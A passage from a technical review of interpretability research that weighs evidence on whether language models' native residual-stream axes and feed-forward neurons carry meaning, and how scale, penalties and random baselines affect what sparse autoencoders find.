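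In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) placed one fixed rotation halfway through each model. The models had 12 layers and 125 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. An extra training penalty pushed the first half to work at right angles to the directions that determine the output, and the second half to work along them.

Across 25 runs with 13 different rotations, average accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage was 26.3 per cent, compared with 26.6 per cent for successful runs without a rotation or penalty. Individual runs ranged from 22.6 to 28.7 per cent. The 26.3 per cent average excludes two further runs, one that failed and one that stopped early. Four of the nine runs without a rotation or penalty also failed to produce a usable model, so the comparison includes only the successful runs of an unstable training procedure.

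Oskin also found that two ordinary models that differed only in their random starting point learned the same task but arranged their concepts differently. Oskin aligned the models' output directions as closely as possible, then measured the angle between their sets of concept directions. It averaged 89.7 degrees, about the same as for unrelated directions (91.4), whereas repeated measurements within one model differed by only about 20 degrees.

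In another experiment, Oskin drew a set of axes at random before training and penalised correlations between coordinates on those axes. Seven of eight runs succeeded, and the squared correlations were 3 to 28 times smaller on the chosen axes than on others. Perplexity rose only from 19.1 to 19.5. Developers may therefore be able to choose some of a model's axes in advance. However, uncorrelated coordinates, such as those produced by whitening, are not necessarily sparse or meaningful.

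All of these results come from one small architecture, and the comparison of concept directions used only two models. That comparison also doesn't show whether either model's native coordinates have meanings. Both models could represent concepts on single coordinates but arrange them differently relative to the output directions, and their concept directions would still look unrelated.

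## Rotation tests: do a model's own coordinates carry meaning?

People can often find a theme in an axis even when nothing about it is special. In Musil and Mareček's intrusion test, people did better than chance even on word2vec's native axes. They might have done equally well on random axes, because words with similar vectors rank close together on any axis. To show that the native axes are special, researchers have to rotate the vectors and check whether the new axes are harder to interpret.

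De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, ran this test on the residual streams of 12 language models. The native coordinates matched other models, human brain activity and linguistic features slightly better than randomly rotated coordinates did, but a rotation learned to improve the match did much better than either. De Varda and colleagues call the native axes "partially canonical", meaning neither arbitrary nor ideal.

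### Axes that recur and axes that match a concept

An axis can be special because it recurs, meaning that separately trained models have coordinates that respond to the same inputs, or because it matches a concept, such as plural nouns. De Varda and colleagues point out that either can be true without the other. If every model had a coordinate that rose with sentence length and the number of commas, that axis would recur without matching any concept a linguist would name.

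Image networks provide a real example of the opposite case. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, looked for units that respond more to faces than to any other category. They found such units in all 36 trained networks but in none of the 20 untrained ones. Yet the average response of these units to 515 photographs varied substantially from one network to another. A unit counts as face-selective whether it responds only to faces or responds to nearly everything and slightly more to faces. People's brains were far more consistent. After correction for noise, responses in the brain's face area typically correlated at 0.98 between individuals, and even the most brain-like network fell 0.32 short of the human level.

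Researchers studying language have long measured the two properties separately. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) ranked the neurons of translation and language models once by how well they matched a linguistic property and once by how well they correlated with neurons in other models.

### Matching coordinates before and after a rotation

De Varda and colleagues gave each model a set of sentences or words and recorded its coordinates. Each target was a coordinate of another model, a small region of a person's brain or a linguistic feature. For each target, they used part of the data to find the model's single coordinate most strongly correlated with it, positively or negatively. The score is the correlation between each matched pair on held-out data, averaged over all targets.

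Next they rotated the model's vectors at random, matched every target again and recalculated the score. They did this for ten rotations and averaged the results. Rotation preserves the distances between the vectors, so any change in the score comes from the axes.

Suppose a model has 768 uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, and one of them matches the target perfectly, so the highest correlation between a native axis and the target is 1. A random rotation spreads that coordinate over all 768 new axes. A typical new axis then has a correlation of about 1/√768, or 0.04, with the target, and the best of them would reach about 0.12 by chance. If the native axes were arbitrary, rotating them would not change the highest correlation on average.

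The researchers also used gradient descent, starting from the native axes, to search for the rotation with the highest matching score. That score estimates how well single axes could match the targets if the axes had been arranged for that purpose.

### Results for twelve models

The models come from six families and have between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. Most are transformers, but three are Mamba models, which process text without attention. De Varda and colleagues paired Pythia-160M with each of the other 11 models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random start. The average score was 0.27 on the native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a difference of 0.021 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027).

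The brain comparison used scans of people reading 627 sentences in two experiments. The scores were 0.065 in the model's own coordinates and 0.054 after rotation in one experiment, and 0.071 and 0.052 in the other.

One test of the linguistic features uses invented words with correct and incorrect endings. Another uses sentences that follow or break rules of grammar, and a third uses phrases that put something in the right or wrong category, such as "caterpillars, and other insects" and "caterpillars, and other gems". The remaining tests use people's ratings of how strongly 13,372 words evoke each sense and of the words' emotional tone.

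| Target | Native score minus rotated score | Cases where native was higher |
|---|---|---|
| Other models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses, 384 sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses, 243 sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Word categories | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

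The advantage is consistent but small. A correlation of 0.27 corresponds to about 7 per cent of the variance in the target, and 0.25 to about 6 per cent. The brain scores are low partly because the scans are noisy. Even the most reliable brain regions correlated with themselves across sessions at only 0.089 and 0.131 on average. Noise reduces the native and rotated scores alike, so the relative losses from rotation (17 and 27 per cent) are more informative than the raw differences.

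The 12 results are also not fully independent, because several models belong to the same family and every pair in the comparison between models includes Pythia-160M. But the effect doesn't depend on similar architecture. The two copies of Pythia-160M had the highest native score of any pair, at 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as it lowered the others. The native advantage was also positive for all eight targets at each of four depths in the network, and statistically significant in 28 of the 32 cases.

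The matching rule allows several target coordinates to share one source coordinate, so one coordinate that tracks a widespread signal could be the best match for hundreds of coordinates in another model. A high score therefore doesn't show that two models have the same axes in a different order.

### How far the native axes are from the best rotation

The learned rotation beat the native axes for every model and every target. Its average scores on the linguistic features ranged from 0.59 for word categories to 0.78 for grammar. De Varda and colleagues had learned a separate rotation for each task, which might have been unfair to the native axes, so they also learned a single rotation for all 16 tasks. Its average scores differed from those of the separate rotations by at most 0.015.

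That result is less surprising given that the 16 tasks contain only 23 quantities to predict and even the smallest models have 768 axes. A rotation can align 23 axes with useful directions and leave the other 745 in whatever directions remain. For linguistic features, the learned rotation therefore mostly measures whether the space contains a good direction for each feature. The space does contain these directions, but they are usually not native axes.

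Matching another model or a brain is harder, because hundreds of targets compete for the same axes. De Varda and colleagues give full figures for a version of the brain test that includes all the language-responsive regions:

| Experiment | Random rotation | Native axes | Learned rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 sentences | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| 243 sentences | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.067 |

In both experiments, the native axes score about a third of the way from random axes to the learned rotation. The best possible rotation may score higher than the learned one, because a rotation of 768 axes has 294,528 adjustable numbers and these were fitted to few sentences. Even the comparison between models, which pooled both sets of sentences, used only about 376.

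### Where scale enters

Before any rotation, De Varda and colleagues represented each sentence by the average of its token vectors. They left out the first token, and also the last if it was punctuation or a special token, because in most of the models these tokens had massive activations and vectors orders of magnitude longer than the rest. Including them inflated the results.

Outlier coordinates could have caused a similar problem. Correlation ignores the scale of a single coordinate, so the native score is the same whether an outlier has a standard deviation of 1 or 30. But a rotated axis mixes coordinates, and the outlier can dominate the mixture. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 30 and the other 767 have a standard deviation of 1, the outlier accounts for an average of 54 per cent of a rotated axis's variance.

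If that outlier is unrelated to the target, a rotated axis that would otherwise correlate with the target at 0.25 correlates at only about 0.17. This drop of 0.08 is nearly four times the difference De Varda and colleagues found between models, and it would appear even if no native axis had any meaning.

Standardising the coordinates before rotating them prevents this, because each coordinate then contributes equally. Standardising afterwards would not change the correlations. The paper's supplement says that the researchers standardised every coordinate after splitting the data, then describes the random rotations. It doesn't say that they standardised before rotating, but that is the natural reading, and only that order would have served a purpose. Differences in scale between coordinates are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

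Standardising doesn't remove correlations between coordinates, and in one model these biased the comparison against the native coordinates. In the late layers of GPT-2 XL, all the native coordinates rise and fall together along one shared direction. If only positive correlations count as matches, a brain region that falls when that direction rises has no good native match. After a random rotation, some axes point the other way and can match it. When De Varda and colleagues counted only positive correlations, the native advantage in one of the brain experiments became marginal. Their main results count both positive and negative correlations, which removes this bias.

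They don't report a version that also divides each sentence's vector by its length. This division changes how sentences rank on every axis, native or rotated, so it could widen or narrow the gap.

### Sparser readouts

A concept can be spread over several native coordinates and still be more concentrated there than on other axes. To test this, De Varda and colleagues fitted a linear formula to predict each linguistic feature from all the coordinates in a layer. They calculated the kurtosis of the formula's weights, which is higher when a few coordinates dominate. In all 12 models, kurtosis was higher on the native axes than after random rotations. They had standardised the coordinates first, so differences in scale don't explain the result.

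De Varda and colleagues describe the result as the model reading each feature from a small subset of its units. But they fitted the formulas themselves, and the model's later layers may use the feature differently. Sparse weights also don't imply sparse vectors. A formula with weights (1, 0) uses only the first coordinate, but the vectors it is applied to could all be as dense as (0.5, 0.5).

They suggest that concentrating each feature on a few units reduces interference between features, but that the model can't give each feature its own axis because it has to fit many features into a limited space. They did not test whether the sparser readouts reduce interference.

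### When the advantage appears

The native advantage develops mostly during training. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. They tested five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, at 29 points in training. The difference between native and rotated scores averaged 0.003 before training, which was not significantly above zero, and 0.014 by the end (interval 0.010 to 0.018).

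The difference between the native and rotated scores increased most after about 60 billion tokens and was still growing at the last checkpoint. In the four larger sizes, both scores peaked early in training, then fell and only partly recovered, while the difference slowly grew, so the increase was not simply a result of the models becoming more alike.

De Varda and colleagues suggest the optimiser Adam as a possible cause, and propose a mechanism involving the feed-forward blocks. A residual coordinate that receives most of its input from a few feed-forward neurons may respond to the same things they do. Neurons that recur across models would then produce residual coordinates that also recur. Nobody has yet tested this by tracing the recurring coordinates back to the neurons that write to them.

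### Feed-forward neurons

A feed-forward neuron is one coordinate of the vector inside a feed-forward block, before the block writes its output to the residual stream. The block applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, which is a reason to expect these coordinates to be special.

A function that replaces negative numbers with zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, (1, −1) becomes (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Rotating the neurons therefore changes what the block computes, unlike rotating the residual stream together with the weights around it.

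*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls such axes a privileged basis, meaning that training favours features that line up with them. It adds that features often don't line up, because a model may spread them across neurons to represent more features.

#### How many neurons recur

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, had already used a rotated baseline to look for neurons that recur across models. They ran five GPT-2 models, trained from different random starts, on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others. They then subtracted the best correlation they found after randomly mixing the other model's neurons within each layer, which approximates a rotation.

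The difference exceeded 0.5 for only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (1.3 per cent) and for 4.2 per cent of those in GPT-2 small. An elementwise nonlinearity therefore doesn't guarantee that most neurons recur strongly.

The neurons that did recur usually had clear interpretations, although recurrence and meaning don't have to go together. Some responded to a particular letter, one to tokens that follow a comma, and another to medical text. Recurring neurons were mostly inactive but occasionally had very high values, whereas the values of other neurons, measured before the nonlinear function, usually resembled a bell curve. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five such models through training and found that more than 80 per cent of recurring neurons still recurred at later stages. Disabling them significantly increased prediction errors.

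#### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons that don't recur can still help explain one model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of neurons that accounts for a given behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, called a circuit. One test was subject–verb agreement, where the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

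They estimated how much each neuron contributed to this preference, then set all but the highest-scoring neurons to their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the preference almost completely.

Arora and colleagues also built circuits from the coordinates of the feed-forward blocks' outputs, which use the axes of the residual stream. With the same method for scoring contributions, these circuits had to be about 100 times larger than those built from neurons. Each output is a linear function of the neurons, so it contains no information that the neurons lack. The difference in size therefore suggests that the neurons' axes separate the computation much better. But the outputs have fewer coordinates than there are neurons, so the comparison is not a pure rotation test.

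Changing individual neurons provides further evidence that they matter. Arora and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 neurons with high contributions. From these they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Altering a group's activity changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

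One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a consistent effect across 50 such questions. Changing its activity switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. These experiments show that some neurons have understandable effects, but because the 23 neurons were hand-picked, they provide little evidence about the other 234.

#### Strong and weak activations

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that a neuron's meaning is clearest when its activation is highest. They tested how well the examples that activate a neuron could be told apart from other examples. Near the top of their activation range, neurons scored about as well as the features of transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate a feed-forward block. Over a wider range, neurons did noticeably worse because their weaker activations fell into several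 unrelated groups. A name based on a neuron's top examples may therefore describe only part of what it does.

They also found that many transcoder features closely match single neurons. In a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, roughly 8,100 of about 32,000 features did. Of these, 94 per cent had a strong match in a second transcoder with a different random start, compared with only about 9 per cent of the other features. Both transcoders approximated the same language model, so this shows that the neurons are a stable part of that model, but not that they recur in other models.

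### Networks for vision and hearing

De Varda and colleagues took their method from work on the senses. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported that axes were consistent between people, between networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brains and networks that handle the same sense. They also found practical benefits of these axes, including fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages.

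According to De Varda and colleagues, the native axes of the convolutional networks that Khosla and colleagues studied are much closer to the best rotation than those of language models. They suggest that language may require more reuse, since one vector has to represent grammar, meaning and the wider context at once. But the architectures also differ. Convolutional networks usually apply a nonlinear function to each unit, and the residual stream has no such function. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare residual streams in vision and language transformers, or feed-forward neurons in both.

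*Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them tend to converge, and can do so even at the level of single units. This could explain why nonlinear units recur. As De Varda and colleagues note, the theory relies on elementwise nonlinear functions, so it doesn't predict the small advantage they found in the residual stream.

Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether particular axes help a network perform its task. They trained 180 image classifiers, rewarding some for matching the axes of a reference network and others for avoiding them. The networks that matched were more accurate at every layer tested, especially the deeper ones. However, the alignment measure depended on the overall arrangement of the vectors as well as the individual units,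 so the networks trained to avoid a match may have done worse because they had to avoid a good arrangement, whatever its axes. Comparing networks that differ only by a rotation at the start of training would isolate the effect of the axes.

### The case for arbitrary axes and the case against

De Varda and colleagues argue that a unit that responds to several unrelated things can still carry more information about a concept than a random direction does. They are replying to the common argument that axes are meaningless because single units often respond this way. Suppose a coordinate is the sum of two independent signals of equal strength, one for plural nouns and one for commas. The coordinate has no single meaning, but it is not arbitrary, because its correlation with each signal is 0.71, far above the 0.04 of a typical random axis in the earlier example with 768 coordinates.

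In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for tangled neurons. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the architecture, and reports that fixing them made 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons interpretable, with the same model size and training data. This supports studying neurons, but the argument doesn't apply to the residual stream, where no nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately.

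Models can also share meaningful structure without sharing native axes. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Hebart, 2026) extracted dimensions from the similarities between objects in 162 vision models. Dimensions that recurred in many models were easier to interpret than those specific to one model. Because the dimensions came from similarities, they need not line up with any model's native axes.

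In a LessWrong post, Guda proposes looking for special directions that change with the model's prediction. If the model is about to output "Paris", the direction is the output vector for "Paris". This direction was about 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variation in the residual stream, but almost any two directions in a space with thousands of axes are nearly at right angles. Better evidence comes from scrambling the directions with the most variation once the predicted token's direction is removed. This changed the first output token for 64 per cent of prompts, while scrambling a random set of directions typically had no effect for more than 20 tokens. But a random set contains much less variation, so the difference may come from the size of the disturbance.

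The evidence is against the strict claim that the residual stream's native axes are arbitrary, since they have an advantage over random axes that grows during training. But there is little reason to interpret them one by one. Elhage and colleagues' models learned normally when random rotations separated the stream from the blocks, and Oskin found unrelated arrangements of concepts in two models that differed only in their random start. A fitted direction usually identifies a concept in the stream much better than the best single coordinate does. Native axes are more promising for feed-forward neurons, particularly for tracing how one model produces an answer.

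The averages do not show whether a few residual coordinates are worth interpreting. A difference of 0.021 could mean that every coordinate recurs very slightly, or that 3 per cent of coordinates have an advantage of 0.7 and the rest have none. Gurnee and colleagues found a small, interpretable minority of this kind among neurons. Separate results for each residual coordinate would show whether the residual stream has one too, and which coordinates belong to it.

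## Sparse autoencoders: what sparsity in a learned dictionary shows

Rotating a space with 768 coordinates always gives 768 axes. If a model stores more features than that, no rotation can give each one its own axis. Many researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, which learn a larger set of directions, called a dictionary, and describe each vector using only a few of them. Training the autoencoder forces these descriptions to be sparse, so their sparsity alone doesn't show that the model itself uses only a few features at a time.

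### More features than coordinates

Researchers call it superposition when a model stores more features than it has coordinates. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but three features can share it if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only f₂ is active, with a strength of 2, the vector is (−1, 1.73). Its dot products with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1. Replacing the negative numbers with zero gives the correct strengths, (0, 2, 0). If f₁ and f₂ are both active with a strength of 2, the vector is (1, 1.73), and the same steps give (1, 1, 0). The right features are active, but at half their true strength, because their directions aren't perpendicular.

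Larger spaces have room for many directions that barely overlap. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) cites a lower limit on the overlap, which implies a typical cosine of at least 0.02 between pairs of 65,536 directions in the 2,304 coordinates of Gemma 2 2B. If the overlaps vary randomly in sign, the error in reading any one feature would be about 0.09 with 20 others active at a strength of 1, and about 5 with all of them active. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once, which is why researchers look for sparse descriptions.

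The directions that autoencoders learn overlap more than they have to. When Miller and colleagues penalised overlap, it fell, and the model's accuracy on mathematics problems did not change significantly. In one example, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model renamed the person in the problem Aquaman and still calculated the right answer.

Interpretable features do not prove superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports better interpretability scores even for dictionaries with fewer entries than the model has coordinates. Some of the benefit therefore comes from choosing better directions, regardless of how many there are.

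### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder gives each dictionary entry a score for the vector x, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active entries to rebuild x:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one entry, and z lists how active each entry is. In the original design, training minimises

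‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second penalises activity, and λ sets its strength.

Newer designs replace the penalty with a rule that sets low scores to zero. TopK keeps the k highest scores for each token. BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active entries than others. JumpReLU keeps only scores that reach a learned threshold. A person or another language model interprets an entry by reading the texts where it is most active.

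### How scale affects the features

#### Penalising absolute size

Training can reduce the penalty without making anything sparser. *Aligned Training* (2026) points out that shrinking the encoder and enlarging the decoder by the same factor leaves x̂ unchanged but can make the penalty arbitrarily small. Steck and colleagues found the same freedom to rescale in recommender models.

One standard remedy resets every decoder vector to length 1 after each training step. The other multiplies each entry's penalty by the length of its decoder vector, so halving the activity and doubling the vector's length leaves the penalty unchanged.

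Neither remedy prevents shrinkage. If one feature is active with strength a and its decoder vector has length 1, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, where z ≥ 0 is the learned activation and λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. The loss is smallest at z = a − λ/2, or at z = 0 if that value is negative. With λ = 1, a strength of 5 becomes 4.5, a strength of 1 becomes 0.5, and a strength of 0.4 becomes 0. Weak features lose the largest share of their strength, and some disappear.

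With a size penalty, multiplying every input by the same constant changes which features the autoencoder keeps. If the inputs are ten times longer, the feature with a strength of 0.4 now has a strength of 4, and the autoencoder keeps it with a value of 3.5. The squared error grows a hundredfold but the penalty only tenfold, which has the same effect as dividing λ by ten. A value of λ that works for one layer may therefore be wrong for another whose vectors are longer. TopK has no size penalty, so rescaling all the inputs and the biases together doesn't change which entries it selects.

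#### The length of each token's vector

Rescaling each token separately also changes how much each token influences the dictionary. A vector twice as long typically has four times the squared error, so longer vectors have more influence. Miller and colleagues divide the error by the length of the input.

*ScopeSAE* (2026) trains one autoencoder on vectors from different layers, whose scales vary widely. It first normalises each vector as LayerNorm does. It also divides the loss by the vector's squared length, but this has little further effect because normalisation has already made the lengths almost equal.

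Vector length can also affect which entries are active. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that rescaling a token's vector multiplies all its scores by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged. Apart from the effect of biases, TopK therefore selects the same entries whatever the vector's length. BatchTopK compares scores across tokens, so tokens with longer vectors have more of their entries selected.

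Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, let training decide how much length should count. Their encoder scores each entry as

score = eᵇ |x|ᵃ cos(x, w) + bias

where x is the centred input and w is the entry's encoder vector, fixed at length 1. With a = 1 the score is an ordinary dot product, up to a constant, and with a = 0 it depends only on direction. Suppose one token has length 100 and a cosine of 0.3 with an entry, and another has length 20 and a cosine of 0.8. The dot products are 30 and 16, so the long token ranks first. With a = 0.26, the value training arrived at, the scores are in the ratio 0.99 to 1.74 (ignoring the bias), and the better-aligned token ranks first.

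On a layer of Qwen3-8B, the ordinary encoder and the one in which each entry learned its own a both explained about 77 per cent of the variance. Naihin and Stambler then trained classifiers that could use only the best entry for each concept. Average accuracy over eight tasks was 66.7 per cent with the ordinary encoder and 81.3 per cent with the other. The gains were largest for recognising natural and programming languages, but the ordinary encoder was 3.5 points better at recognising sentiment.

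The entries found only by the ordinary encoder were active 22 times as often on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors as on the quarter with the shortest. For the entries found only by the new encoder, the ratio was 4.7. Many of the ordinary encoder's entries were therefore detecting vector length. But a language model judged about 20 per cent of the entries interpretable for both encoders.

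Some of the gain must have another cause, because the new encoder was still 5 to 7 points better with TopK, where length hardly affects the ranking within a token. Fixing the encoder vectors at length 1 may explain this. In the reconstruction results, the ordinary autoencoder's output was 9.5 times as long as its input on the longest quarter of tokens. Errors that large would push the overall variance explained far below zero, so the 77 per cent must come from different tokens or a different kind of average.

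#### One direction that outweighs the rest

The scale of massive activations can also make an autoencoder's reconstruction score misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that the first principal component held 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of the models it studied. An autoencoder can therefore score well by reconstructing that one component. The paper's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the first component.

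TopK also doesn't determine how this component is divided between entries. Suppose it lies along the first axis, and a token has the vector (100, 0). One entry pointing along (1, 0) can rebuild it with an activity of 100. Two entries pointing along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also rebuild it, with an activity of 83.3 each. Both solutions have no reconstruction error and are equally good under TopK if they fit within its limit, so separate training runs can end up with different ones. A size penalty favours the first, because its activities add up to 100 instead of 167.

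Deleting one of the two entries leaves (50, −66.7), a large error in a direction the original vector didn't have. Such an entry looks very important even though another run may not contain it. Delisle and Tan ranked entries by how much deleting them harmed the model's predictions, then looked for the top 50 in other runs. They counted an entry as recurring if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one in another run.

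| Model | Variance on first component | Top 50 recurring, TopK | Top 50 recurring, BatchTopK | Top 50 recurring, size penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6% | 33% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 17.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56% | 62% | 97% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10% | 14% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90% | 90% | 95% |

The penalty that shrinks activities makes the most important entries much more reproducible. Adding it to TopK on GPT-2 raised recurrence among the top 50 entries from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, with almost no change in sparsity or error. The two-entry example doesn't fully explain this improvement, because it implies that the penalty would favour a single aligned entry, but the number of partly aligned entries rose from 65 to 1,307 per run.

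Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove the first component before training and add it back afterwards. This raised recurrence among the top 50 entries to between 73 and 99.5 per cent in the affected models. But across whole dictionaries only 44 to 68 per cent of entries recurred, so massive activations explain only part of the disagreement between runs.

#### Penalties that ignore scale

A scale-free penalty avoids shrinkage, because training gains nothing by making every activity smaller. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, use a form of the Hoyer measure:

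density = (‖z‖₁ / ‖z‖₂ − 1) / (√n − 1)

Here z lists one entry's activities over n tokens, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values and ‖z‖₂ is the Euclidean length of z. The density is 0 if the entry is active on only one token and 1 if it is equally active on all of them. Values drawn from a bell curve have a density of about 0.8.

An entry that is equally active on k of n tokens scores (√k − 1) / (√n − 1). For 100 of 10,000 tokens, the score is 0.09, well above the limit of k/n, or 0.01, that Dooms and Gauderis give. The measure applies along an axis, over many tokens, so it does not directly limit how many entries are active on any one token.

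The length of a token's vector can still affect measured sparsity. A bilinear autoencoder multiplies two linear functions of the input to get each activity, so doubling a vector's length multiplies its activities by four. Unless the inputs have equal lengths, a dictionary entry can score as sparse partly because a few tokens have very long vectors.

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, add a learned offset, so that an entry can count as sparse if its activities gather around any value, not just zero. They also argue that squared scores are naturally sparser than linear ones. For random vectors of length 1 with 1,024 coordinates, they calculate that a linear score exceeds 0.5 about 10⁵⁶ times as often as a squared score does. This extra sparsity comes from using the same threshold for both scores, since a squared score above 0.5 corresponds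 to a linear score above 0.71 or below −0.71. With matching thresholds, the squared entry would be active twice as often as the linear one, because it responds to both ends of its direction.

### Testing what training forces to be sparse

A TopK autoencoder with k = 64 never uses more than 64 dictionary entries per input, even when the input is random noise, so sparsity alone is not evidence about the model. That evidence has to come from controlled tests of, for example, how well the active entries reconstruct the vector, whether people can interpret them, or what happens when researchers change them.

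#### Transformers with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model described each dictionary entry, and they tested whether the description predicted where the entry was active. Among the larger models, the random-weight versions often scored about as well as the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only when they gave every occurrence of a word a new random input vector.

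This last control suggests that random models score so well because they still receive a consistent vector for each word, and random weights do not erase the differences between words. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sparse sum of new directions. An autoencoder can then find a dictionary entry that responds to a single word, and such an entry is easy to describe.

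The features did differ in complexity. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. In random models, they mostly kept responding to one or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that average interpretability scores don't capture this difference, but they don't argue that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found a clearer contrast between trained and random-weight models in native coordinates. It ran the same search on both and found no coherent features in the three random-weight models.

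#### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model but limited what the autoencoder could learn. They froze the decoder at random directions, froze the encoder at random values, or required each decoder vector to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. They report that these baselines scored close to fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), classification with single dictionary entries (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

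The third restriction still lets a dictionary learn a lot. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting direction, compared with about 0.02 for a random vector in Gemma-2-2B's space. The stricter baselines fell further behind on some tests. With 160 active entries, a fully trained JumpReLU autoencoder explained 85 per cent of the variance and the partly restricted one 79 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for a fixed decoder and 60 per cent for a fixed encoder. The fixed decoder and fixed encoder were also clearly worse at editing facts.

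Even the fixed decoder scored 0.70 on classification, matching full training. Its encoder could still learn to detect concepts, and a dictionary with 73,728 entries has many chances to include one that matches a given concept. Naihin and Stambler's main result uses this kind of test. They compared dictionaries of equal size, so the improvement is real, but it doesn't show that the new entries are the model's own features.

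Korznikov and colleagues also tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data built from known directions. Each vector combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and some directions appeared much more often than others. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, mostly the common ones. The fourth, TopK, found 43 per cent, and nearly all of them when every direction was equally common. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild vectors fairly well with a largely wrong dictionary.

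Counting the entries that affect a model's output can also mislead. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026), a trained autoencoder had 328 such entries, but replacing its encoder with a random one raised the count to 3,040. The random encoder activated nearly every entry, including many the trained encoder would have left at zero.

#### Features that return in other runs

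If the data determine a feature, separate training runs should find it. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 dictionary entries and a different random start. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but most entries appeared in either nearly all runs or almost none.

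The stable entries carried most of the useful information. Removing them harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which were active less often. Substrings were mentioned in 38.9 per cent of the descriptions of unstable entries, compared with 11.3 per cent for stable ones. The unstable entries still covered similar regions of the space in different runs, as if each run had used different axes for the same region.

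Delisle and Tan found that important entries rarely recur, which seems to contradict this, but the two groups looked at different parts of the dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of entries. Delisle and Tan looked at the 50 entries with the largest effects, where a few dozen fragments of the first principal component dominate. Across all entries, they found that more important ones were slightly more likely to recur.

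### Entries that are active on many tokens

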